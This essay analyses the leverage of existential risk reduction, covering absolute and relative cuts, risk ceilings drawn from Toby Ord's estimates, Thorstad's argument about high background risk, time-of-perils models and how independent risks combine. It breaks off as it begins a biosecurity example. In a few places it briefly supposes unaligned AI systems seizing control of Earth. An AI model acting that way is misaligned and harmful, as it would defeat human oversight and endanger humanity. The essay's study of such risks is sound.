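# Leverage in existential risk reduction: how the size of a risk limits what an intervention can achieve

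## What it means to reduce an existential risk, and what limits the reduction

An existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of such a catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes any permanent, drastic loss of that potential, most plainly through human extinction, but also through a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover or a dystopia from which they never escape. Ord surveyed existential risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

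Estimates of existential risk depend on whether they count only permanent catastrophes. In an interview, *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The cosmologist Martin Rees had earlier given civilisation even odds of getting through the twenty-first century. Ord said much of the gap arose because Rees had counted collapses that later generations might repair, which Ord had left out.

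Some efforts to lower these probabilities achieve more than others. Leverage is the reduction in existential risk, in percentage points, that a given amount of extra money or work produces. An intervention cannot remove more risk than there is, so effort against a very small risk can achieve little, however well directed. Effort against a large risk could achieve more, but it may achieve nothing, because a large risk can also be hard to reduce.

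### Absolute and relative reductions

Suppose a policy lowers a risk from 10% to 9%. The absolute reduction is one percentage point, and the relative reduction is a tenth of the original risk. A phrase such as "a 10% reduction in risk" can mean either kind of reduction.

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) shows how much relative and absolute reductions can differ. A relative reduction of 10% lowers a risk of 80% to 72%, a risk of 20% to 18%, and a risk of 2% to 1.8%. An absolute reduction of ten percentage points lowers 80% to 70% and 20% to 10%, and it eliminates a 10% risk. A relative reduction of *f* turns a risk *r* into (1 − *f*)*r*, while an absolute reduction of *a* turns it into *r* − *a*, so the two are equal when *a* = *f* × *r*. One percentage point is a tenth of a 10% risk but half of a 2% risk, so the same absolute reduction requires a larger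 relative reduction when the risk is smaller.

Percentage points are too coarse to measure the risk reduction from most real projects, so writers on the subject often use basis points instead. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001. For example, a fall in risk from 10% to 9.99% is a reduction of one basis point.

Each of these figures covers a period of time, usually a century. Thorstad separates the risk in a single period from the cumulative risk, which is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk in each period is *r* and there are *N* periods, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. A constant risk of 1 in 6 per century gives a cumulative risk of about 84% over ten centuries. A project that affects only the present century can reduce only that century's 1 in 6 risk.

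### The leverage identity and the ceiling

Let a project cost *C* dollars and cut a risk *r* by the fraction *f*. It removes *r* × *f* of absolute risk, and dividing by the cost gives its leverage:

leverage = *r* × (*f* / *C*)

Leverage is the size of the risk times the relative reduction per dollar. A project that costs $10 million and removes one basis point of risk has a leverage of 0.1 basis points per million dollars. The inverse, the cost per basis point, is often easier to use. In this example it is $10 million.

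Since *f* cannot be greater than 1, the project cannot remove more than *r*, the whole of the risk it addresses. This maximum is the project's ceiling. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the ceiling is 10 basis points. A project may also achieve nothing, or it may backfire, in which case *f* is negative and the project adds to the risk.

The identity holds by definition, so it cannot show that large risks are the better target. That depends on how *f* / *C* changes as *r* grows. If a risk ten times as large were also ten times as expensive to cut by any given fraction, leverage would be the same for both. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes the value of an extra dollar to be the importance of a problem times the percentage of the problem that the dollar solves, which has the same form as the leverage identity. Its example is a huge pile of rubbish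 in a backyard, where the cost of clearing is roughly proportional to the amount hauled away. If the pile were twice as large, clearing all of it would do twice as much good, but each dollar would remove half as large a share, so a dollar would do as much good as before. Whether the cost of reducing existential risks scales with their size in this way is an empirical question.

### How far the estimates range

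Ord's figures for the next hundred years, listed in Aird's (2020) database of published estimates, give an idea of how much ceilings differ. The right-hand columns below are calculated from the odds.

| Source of existential risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | Ceiling in basis points | Relative cut that removes one basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
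| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 333 | 0.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | impossible |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 | about 1,667 | 0.06% |

"Unaligned" artificial intelligence means, roughly, AI systems that pursue aims at odds with human values. Aird could not tell from the book whether the 1 in 10 covers only catastrophes caused by systems that seize control for their own ends, or also others, such as those caused by systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner. This matters to anyone using the figure as a ceiling, because work on one kind of AI catastrophe can remove only that kind's share of the risk.

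Ord offers the numbers as orders of magnitude and says that each could easily be three times higher or lower. Aird found even that surprisingly confident, and noted that the uncertainty is uneven for the largest risks: the true risk from AI cannot be a hundred times Ord's figure, but it could be a hundredth of it. James Fodor's reply to Ord puts the existential risk from unaligned AI even lower, at 0.05%. On Fodor's figure, the ceiling for work on AI falls from 1,000 basis points to 5, which is below Ord's ceiling for nuclear war but still 500 times his ceiling for asteroids and comets. So the contrast between the top and the bottom of the table is firm, but the contrast between neighbouring risks is much weaker.

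A ceiling also has to include the indirect ways a problem raises existential risk. Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change covers catastrophes that climate change itself causes. In an interview quoted in Aird's database, Ord also guessed how much lower total existential risk would be if the next century had no climate problem, which would free the people and international goodwill now devoted to it. Aird reads his very rough answer as between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, or 10 to 100 basis points. War between great powers is not in the table, but in a passage reproduced in the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord suggests that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if everyone knew that no such war would happen. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 167 basis points, so peacemaking between great powers would have a ceiling many times that of work confined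 to the direct effects of nuclear war.

### An example with $10 million

An organisation that spends $10 million to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk, about the size of Ord's figure for asteroids and comets, removes 0.01 basis points of risk, at a cost of $1 billion per basis point. If it instead spends the money on cutting a 10% risk by one part in a thousand, to 9.99%, it removes one basis point for $10 million. The small cut to the large risk reduces absolute risk a hundred times as much as eliminating the small risk.

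The first half of this comparison is sound. The organisation could not have removed more than 0.01 basis points of risk, because that was all the risk there was. Since it spent $10 million, it could not have paid less than $1 billion per basis point. The size of a risk limits how much a project can remove, but it limits leverage only once the cost is known. Someone who eliminated the same risk for $10,000 would have paid only $1 million per basis point.

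The second half assumes that $10 million buys a cut of one part in a thousand, and the size of the risk is no evidence for that. If the money bought a cut of one part in 100,000, the organisation would remove 0.01 basis points, no more than the one that eliminated the small risk. With a cut of one part in a million, it would remove only a tenth as much. At the other extreme, eliminating the 10% risk outright would cost $10,000 per basis point, a price that nobody should expect. A project can reduce a 10% risk by at most 1,000 basis points, but it might also achieve nothing or increase the risk. Estimating where a particular project falls in that range requires evidence about the project and the problem.

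### Risk with and without the efforts people will make

A forecaster who says that a risk is 10% may mean the risk that remains after governments, companies and researchers do what they are likely to do about it, or the risk if nobody did anything. Published estimates mix the two, and Aird warns that it is often hard to be sure what conditions an estimator has assumed.

Ord's estimates allow for humanity recognising the dangers and making substantial efforts against them. They would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, with concern and resources staying where they were when he wrote. He compares this to Russian roulette, with humanity heading for a game with two bullets in the gun but probably removing one before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers give a risk of 1 in 3, and one bullet gives his published estimate of 1 in 6. Even the 1 in 3 is lower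 than the risk would be if all work on reducing it stopped, because business as usual includes the efforts already under way.

A new organisation can reduce a risk by at most the amount that would remain after everyone else's efforts. Suppose a risk would be 20% if nobody acted and is 10% given the efforts people will make. A newcomer that cuts the remaining risk by one part in a thousand removes one basis point (0.01 percentage points). An evaluator who started from 20% would credit it with two, by counting reduction that others would have achieved anyway. For the field as a whole, starting from 10% would be a mistake. The field's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with its work and what would have happened without it, so it includes the ten percentage points that the 10% estimate has already subtracted.

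Estimates of existential risk also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's efforts. In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book appeared, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. The world was no longer on the worst of the standard emissions pathways, partly because people had acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The new range made extreme warming look less probable, but the climate's actual sensitivity had not changed. Only the change in emissions reduced the risk in the sense that matters for leverage. Asteroid surveys mostly change the estimate rather than the risk, since plotting an asteroid's orbit does not alter it. Ord thought that nuclear risk had risen, after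 Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction, so his 2020 table does not reflect his later views.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky, a researcher on charitable giving, devised a widely used way of comparing problems around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it in quantitative form the next year. It multiplies three factors to give the good done per dollar. Importance is the good done by solving one per cent of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a one per cent increase in effort solves. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases total spending, so it is higher when people already spend less. For an existential risk, importance is the size of the risk, and tractability multiplied by neglectedness is the relative reduction per dollar.

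A $10 million example shows how the last two factors work. If a field already spends $100 million on a 10% risk, another $10 million increases spending by 10%. If that increase cuts the risk by one part in a thousand, the tractability is 0.01 and the money removes one basis point. In a field that already spends $1 billion, the same $10 million increases spending by only 1% and, at the same tractability, removes a tenth of a basis point. Lofthouse reports that Ord's favourite case of neglect is the body that administers the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. Its annual budget was $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. A further $10 million would have multiplied its resources eightfold, though that ratio alone is not enough to estimate how much risk the larger body would remove.

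Ord recommends dividing the world's spending in proportion to each risk's share of the total risk when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more so. On his estimates, $1 billion would split into $600 million for AI, $200 million for engineered pandemics, $6 million for nuclear war and $6,000 for asteroids and comets, with most of the rest going to risks that the table above leaves out. This split assumes that every risk is equally tractable, and *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* notes that Ord's chapter gives no method for measuring tractability. It also gives a reason to doubt that money is a fair measure of neglect, since two pandemic projects costing $1 million each reduce measured neglect by the same amount even if only one of them works.

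## Whether a higher risk makes its reduction more valuable

The value of surviving this century depends on how long humanity lasts afterwards. If existential risk is high now and stays high, humanity will probably not last long, so surviving this century is worth less than it seems. Leverage is measured in percentage points of existential risk, and Ord's rule for dividing money uses each risk's share of the total. Both treat a percentage point of risk as worth the same however dangerous the rest of the future is.

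The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concludes from this that a high estimate of existential risk weakens the case for reducing that risk, unless it will soon fall. He argues against people who believe both that existential risk is very high, say 20% this century, and that reducing it is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. He disputes their calculations but accepts their ethics for the sake of argument, counting future lives in full and ranking actions by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

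### A constant risk in every century

Thorstad takes his starting model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of an existential catastrophe. The model covers extinction only, so nothing of value follows a catastrophe. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − *r*, the present century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum

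*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by the fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*, the same absolute reduction as in the leverage identity. Survivors gain this century's value *v* and then face the same prospects as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*, so the project is worth

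(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20% removes ten percentage points, while halving a risk of 2% removes only one. But survivors face the same risk again in every later century, so survival is worth 5*v* in the more dangerous world and 50*v* in the safer one, where *v* is the value of one century. Either reduction is therefore worth 0.5*v*.

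An absolute cut of size *a* is worth *a* × *v*/*r*, which falls as the risk *r* rises. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2%, a hundred times as much. However, the cut may be much harder to achieve when the risk is 0.2%, because it would halve the risk.

The model also puts a low limit on the value of any project. A project that eliminated this century's risk altogether would have an *f* of 1 and a gain of *v*, the value of a single century of human existence. In Thorstad's example, an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth has an expected value of one trillionth of *v*, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

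### Period risk and cumulative risk

Many of the larger estimates of the value of reducing existential risk start from the number of people who could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that reducing existential risk by "a mere one-millionth of one percentage point" would be worth at least a hundred million lives (10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8).

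In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, an earlier version of the article on relative and absolute reductions, Thorstad (2023) objects that this is true only of cumulative risk. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving a billion years (ten million centuries), the risk per century would have to be about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, but his equation gives 1.8.) Many writers put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. A tiny cut in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous cut in period risk, which later generations would have to maintain. If the present generation runs a risk of 1 in 10, then 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

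The constant-risk model also gives the value of cutting this century's risk alone by one-millionth of a percentage point. The figures below are calculated from Bostrom's scenario, which has a billion lives in each century, and are not Thorstad's own.

| Risk in each later century | Centuries that survivors can expect, including this one | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
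| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| None | 10 million | 100 million |

The same reduction in risk is worth two million times as much if later centuries are safe as if each carries a 20% risk. For a project that affects only this century, Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives is right only if survivors can expect almost no risk afterwards.

### A future that grows more valuable

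Later centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives, so a constant value per century could understate what is at stake. Thorstad considers two kinds of growth. With linear growth, the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v*, and the *n*th *nv*. With quadratic growth, the *n*th century is worth *n*^2 × *v*. A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth *fv*/*r* under linear growth and *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*^2 under quadratic growth. He gives these values for a relative cut of 10%:

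| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* |
| 0.02% | 0.1*v* | 500*v* | about 5,000,000*v* |

Growth makes the cut more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so when the risk is low. With growth, most of the value lies in distant centuries, which humanity is less likely to reach when the risk is high. Humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries at a risk of 20% per century, compared with 98% at 0.2%. The same relative cut is worth a hundred times less at the higher risk under linear growth, and about 11,000 times less under quadratic growth.

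In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a shorter statement of the argument for a general audience, Thorstad applies it to public debate. People who want more work on existential risk tend to argue that the risk is alarmingly high, and their critics tend to reply that it is low. If the risk will stay at its present level, each side's claim may support the other side's conclusion.

Longer-lasting projects do not remove the difficulty. In the constant-value model, eliminating all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth *N* × *v*. Permanently cutting the risk per century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, would raise the value of the future from 4*v* to about 4.56*v*. Even a permanent cut of 90% would add only 45*v*. The gain becomes very large only if the permanent cut is close to total.

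In a *Summary* of Thorstad's argument, Riley Harris adds that permanently lowering the risk to a fixed level is worth roughly the same whatever the starting risk. For example, lowering it to 0.1% per century is worth 995*v* from a starting risk of 20% and 950*v* from 2%, although the reduction from 20% is much larger.

### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the most promising solution is to suppose that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation acquires the means to destroy itself before it learns to control them, but becomes much safer if it survives. This would make the present century unusually important, because surviving it could lead to a very long future.

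To model this, Thorstad lets the perilous period last *N* centuries, including the present one, with a risk of *r* in each. Afterwards the risk drops permanently to a lower level, *s*. A future that begins in safety is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, by the same sum as before, and *V*_safe stands for that value below. Humanity reaches safety with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is worth

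*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*_safe

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous period, and it cannot exceed one century's value. The part after it is the gain from being more likely to reach safety. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*, but survivors must still get through the other *N* − 1 perilous centuries, which they do with probability (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1).

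Thorstad works out the value of a 10% relative cut when the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

(His text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and his table both give 16.) In the constant-risk model, the same cut is worth 0.1*v*. It is worth 1,600 times as much if two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01%, but no more than 0.1*v* if there are fifty perilous centuries. The gain is large only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low.

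### The level of risk at which a cut achieves most

The time-of-perils formula also shows when a higher risk makes a project more valuable. The calculations here are arithmetic from the formula and do not appear in Thorstad's paper. Hold *f*, *N* and the later risk fixed, and look at the factor *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). Raising *r* gives this century's project more risk to remove, but it also makes survivors less likely to get through the remaining perilous centuries. The derivative of the factor is

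(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 2) × (1 − *Nr*)

which is positive while *r* is below 1/*N* and negative once *r* is above it. The factor therefore peaks at *r* = 1/*N*. With one perilous century it rises all the way to a risk of 100%. With two perilous centuries the peak is at 50%, with five it is at 20%, and with twenty it is at 5%.

Multiplying the same factor by *f* gives the absolute reduction in cumulative risk over the whole perilous period. For a project of fixed cost, this reduction is its leverage. For a 10% relative cut in risk this century, the reduction in basis points is as follows.

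| Risk per perilous century | 1 perilous century | 5 perilous centuries | 20 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 19 |
| 20% | 200 | 82 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 500 | 31 | 0.001 |

A project that reduces a 20% risk per century achieves twenty times as much as one that makes the same relative cut in a 1% risk if the danger ends with this century, but only about a third as much if the danger lasts for twenty centuries. Someone who expects the danger to last about five centuries has no reason to value a project less when the estimated risk per century rises from 5% to 20%.

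In all these comparisons, the risk rises in every perilous century at once. If new evidence raises the estimate for this century alone, the value of a given relative cut always goes up. In the constant-value model, if the risk is *r* this century and *s* in every later century, the cut is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*s*. With a risk of 20% now and 2% later, it is worth 10*fv*, and with 2% now and 20% later, it is worth 0.1*fv*. The cut's value rises with the risk this century and falls with the risk afterwards. These effects cancel in the original model only because it uses the same number for both risks. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 covers only the next hundred years, so it does not determine *s*.

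### More paths for risk and value

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán extends the model to twenty scenarios, which combine four paths for extinction risk with five paths for the value of the future. He measures time in years instead of centuries and lets a project's effect last from one year to thousands of years.

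In one of his examples, the extinction risk is about 0.22% per year for a century, or 1 in 5 in total, and 0.01% per year after that. A project that halves the risk for the first five years raises the chance of surviving them by about 0.56 percentage points. Over a horizon of 10,000 years, humanity can expect about 5,100 years of life at today's value, so the project is worth 28.6 of those years.

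Halving all extinction risk is far beyond any real project, so he also calculates the value of a relative cut of 0.01%. The table gives his results for a cut that lasts five years, measured in years of the world at its present value.

| Path of extinction risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| Falling gradually to a floor | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
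| One perilous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 |

The cut in risk is about 18 times as valuable with a single perilous period as with constant risk if the value of the future stays flat, and about 160,000 times as valuable if that value grows with the cube of time, which researchers have used to represent a civilisation spreading through space. A second perilous period lowers the value of the cut by just under a fifth, so the large results require long stretches of low risk but not that danger never returns. In these settings, the cut is worth barely more when risk declines gradually than when it stays constant.

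These numbers depend heavily on the risk that remains after reaching safety. Muñoz Morán's default is a continuing risk of 0.01% per year, or about 1% per century. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is about 4 × 10^−44. Anyone who expects a mature civilisation to last for millions of years would set this continuing risk far lower, which would make reaching safety much more valuable. He proves that the expected value of the future stays finite in his scenarios as long as the risk settles at some level above zero, but the proof fails if the risk decays to zero.

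The length of a project's effect also matters, though with diminishing returns. If risk and value stay constant, a risk reduction that lasts five years is worth almost five times as much as one that lasts a year, but one that lasts 2,000 years is worth only about 1.5 times as much as one that lasts 500. Muñoz Morán doubts that many projects reduce risk for longer than 50 years, because political and technological change would blunt their effects and someone else would probably have done something similar in the meantime. For example, a treaty that lasts two centuries has a counterfactual effect of only twenty years if another government would have secured it twenty years later.

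### Doubts about lasting safety

The time of perils hypothesis gives the large values in Thorstad's table only if risk falls from 20% per century to 0.1% or less, at least a 200-fold drop, and stays there. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely. The usual reason for believing that risk is high now is that new technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning seems to imply more danger later.

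Sagan and Ord both hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would happen quickly or how it would reduce risk so much. He takes greater international unity as an example. A country with a twentieth of the world's population has reason to care about a twentieth of the people a catastrophe would kill. Joining it to a world government would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, and he thinks pessimists need a much larger change. The comparison is loose, because a twentyfold rise in concern could reduce a neglected risk by a factor larger or smaller than twenty. It is harder to answer his point about patience, which is that voters would probably reject a government that made great sacrifices for people in the far future if they were not willing to make them themselves.

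Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument for eventual safety, which Thorstad considers the best available. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of a safety sector. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose from a catastrophe. A society that allocates its resources optimally therefore moves workers and researchers into the safety sector. Under a range of assumptions, risk rises at first and then falls exponentially towards zero.

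Thorstad doubts that this model describes the risks that matter most. The risks from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI grow with technology more than with consumption, and technology supports the safety sector as well as the rest of the economy. Safety research can also add to the danger. For example, learning to deflect asteroids could give someone the means to direct one at Earth. Real societies also don't allocate their resources optimally. Every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others.

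Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive an AI system that had taken control of Earth, or that it would keep out an engineered pathogen. He accepts that distance might protect a civilisation spread across many star systems. But spreading that far would take many millennia, and if the risk is 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty centuries.

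These objections weaken the arguments Thorstad considers, but he leaves out the important argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils. It might do so, for example, by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage existential risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper to settle. Since AI is also the largest source of risk in Ord's estimates, many pessimists expect its arrival to decide whether humanity becomes safe. Thorstad's case against the time of perils therefore doesn't address much of their view.

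### How much credence lasting safety needs

The time of perils can dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks it improbable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay by the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, illustrates this with two cautious guesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state with almost no existential risk and, if it could, a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it on the way. Preventing a catastrophe today then has 1% of the value it would have if safety were certain to follow, which is still astronomical if the safe future is astronomically valuable.

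The 10% chance of surviving the journey is less generous than it may look, since it corresponds to about ten perilous centuries at a risk of 20% per century. The essay also argues that a civilisation that lasts only 10,000 years might still create enormous value, for example through large numbers of happy digital minds. This reply works best if value rises quickly, because growth in the first century or two would count almost in full even at high risk. The slower growth in Thorstad's table adds most of its value later, when a high risk would probably already have ended civilisation.

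A mixture of the two models gives a rough idea of how much credence is enough. Let *q* be the probability that lasting safety begins after this century, and suppose that otherwise the risk stays at *r* for ever. Let *L* be the number of centuries that survivors can expect if safety comes, including this one. A relative cut of *f* is then worth

*fv* × [*q* × *r* × *L* + (1 − *q*)]

This calculation is also derived from the models, and its formula does not appear in the essay or in Thorstad's papers. Suppose the present risk is 20% and safety means a risk of 0.1% per century, so *L* is 1,000. The cut is worth 200*fv* if safety is certain and *fv* if it is impossible. A 10% credence in safety makes it worth about 21*fv*, and a 1% credence about 3*fv*. A small credence therefore restores only a small share of the value when the safe era is fairly short. If the safe era lasts a billion years,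 *L* is ten million, and a 1% credence makes the cut worth about 20,000*fv*. A sceptic's credence would have to be below about 1 in 2 million for the safe future to add less than *fv*.

The mixture also changes the effect of a higher risk. If *q* stays the same, the value of the cut rises with *r*, even if *q* is well below a half. But *q* may fall, because someone who learns that the present risk is higher than they thought may reasonably become less confident that safety will follow.

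Thorstad rejects the argument that even a small credence in lasting safety makes reducing risk very valuable. He finds lasting safety implausible and thinks nobody has given enough evidence for it. Picking a figure such as 1% does not supply that evidence. He thinks people who make strong claims about the distant future should argue for the probabilities they assign, and that without such arguments the probabilities should stay low. A reader of the essay made the related complaint that the argument, which began with dangerous technology and a large future population, now also needs a technology that can remove every other danger. People who do not expect superintelligent AI have little reason to accept that addition.

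This answer is partly fair, because the essay's 10% figures are illustrations and not estimates. But Thorstad's 2022 paper does not establish a low enough probability either. Thorstad finds the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive and the hypothesis probably false, and a person can agree with both judgements while giving it a probability of 5%. To keep the value of risk reduction modest, the probability must be low enough to offset the length of the safe era. Depending on that length, this could mean less than 1 in 200 or less than 1 in 2 million. Criticism of the existing arguments cannot justify a figure as small as 1 in 2 million. Near-certainty that risk will never fall also needs support, because on the pessimists' own account risk has already changed greatly once, with the arrival of modern technology.

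The dispute is therefore about the risk that survivors will face in later centuries, specifically how likely it is to fall and how low it would go. Both sides can accept the algebra and the same estimate of this century's risk. Whether an extra dollar does more good against existential risk or against poverty depends heavily on assumptions about this later risk, for which there is little evidence.

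The risk in later centuries matters much less to a choice between two existential risks. If two projects both act only on this century's risk, each percentage point they remove protects the same future, worth *v*/*s* in the model with a risk of *s* in every later century. A high later risk can sharply lower the value of either project, as Thorstad found when he recalculated a published estimate for biosecurity. But it lowers both in the same proportion, so the project that removes more risk per dollar is still better. The ranking can change only if one project also reduces the risk in later centuries, or leaves survivors with a better or safer world than the other does.

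## Reducing one risk when others remain

Humanity faces several existential risks at once, and escaping one catastrophe helps little if another follows. A project can therefore reduce the risk it addresses by more than it improves humanity's overall chance of survival. The difference depends on background risk, the existential risk from all other sources.

### How independent risks combine

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks this century, one of 10% and one of 50%. It survives only if it escapes both, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

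| Risk removed | Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | – |
| The 10% risk | 50% | 5 |
| The 50% risk | 90% | 45 |
| Both | 100% | 55 |

Removing the 10% risk would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points if it were the only risk. Here it adds only five, because the other risk still has a 50% chance of destroying humanity. Removing both risks adds 55 points, more than the 50 points the separate gains total, because removing either risk increases the benefit of removing the other.

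Let *B* be the chance of surviving every other risk. A project that cuts a risk *r* by the fraction *f* raises the overall chance of survival by *f* × *r* × *B*, so the leverage identity gains a factor:

leverage = *r* × *B* × (*f* / *C*)

This factor favours work on large risks, since for someone working on the largest risk, the other risks are all smaller. In the example, one risk is five times the size of the other, but removing it gains nine times as much. If both risks are cut by the same fraction, the gains are proportional to the odds of each catastrophe, *r*/(1 − *r*), which are 1 to 9 for a 10% risk and 1 to 1 for a 50% risk.

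At Ord's estimated levels of risk, the correction within one century is small. If his total of 1 in 6 came from independent risks, the chance of surviving all the other risks besides engineered pandemics would be about 86%, so a project that removed one basis point of pandemic risk would add about 0.86 basis points to the overall chance of survival. Ord's uncertainty about each figure, a factor of three in either direction, matters far more.

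### Risks that overlap or work together

This calculation assumes that the two risks are independent. If the 10% and 50% catastrophes could never happen in the same century, the chance of survival would be 40%, and removing the smaller risk would raise it by the full ten points. If the smaller catastrophe happened only in centuries when the larger one would also happen, removing it would not change the chance of survival.

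Some disasters threaten extinction only in combination. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), published in the journal *Risks*, treats these as a separate category. It cites Lopes and colleagues, who used scenario planning to describe three combinations of natural and man-made disasters that could kill everyone.

Such combinations reverse the arithmetic in the table. Suppose two disasters each have an independent 20% chance of happening this century, and humanity can survive either one but not both. The risk of extinction is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Preventing either disaster removes all four percentage points, and preventing the other as well removes nothing more. If a different organisation works on each disaster and an evaluator credits each organisation with four points, the evaluator counts the same reduction twice.

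### The magnitude gap

When risks are very small, background risk hardly matters and the separate risks can be added. The gain from a project then depends on how much it reduces the total, and the largest risk may account for nearly all of it. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* calls this a "magnitude gap". In its example, the largest extinction risk is 10^−5 per year, the next largest is 10^−10, and the rest are smaller still. Cutting the largest by 10% would do more for human survival than halving all the others.

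The 10% cut removes a risk of 10^−6 per year, while halving the second-largest risk removes 5 × 10^−11, 20,000 times less. In general, cutting one risk by 10% reduces total risk more than halving all the others does if that risk is more than five times their total.

On Ord's estimates, cutting the risk from AI by 10% would remove 100 basis points of risk, while halving all natural risk would remove only about half a basis point. But all the risks other than AI together come to about 667 basis points, so halving them would remove over three times as much as the 10% cut in AI risk.

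The comparison leaves out the cost of reducing each risk, so a risk thousands of times smaller than another may still deserve attention if it is extremely cheap to reduce.

### A biosecurity programme in a dangerous world

Background risk affects a project's value much more when that risk continues through later centuries. Thorstad demonstrates this with a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose 2017 paper he calls the most-cited discussion of existential risks from biology.

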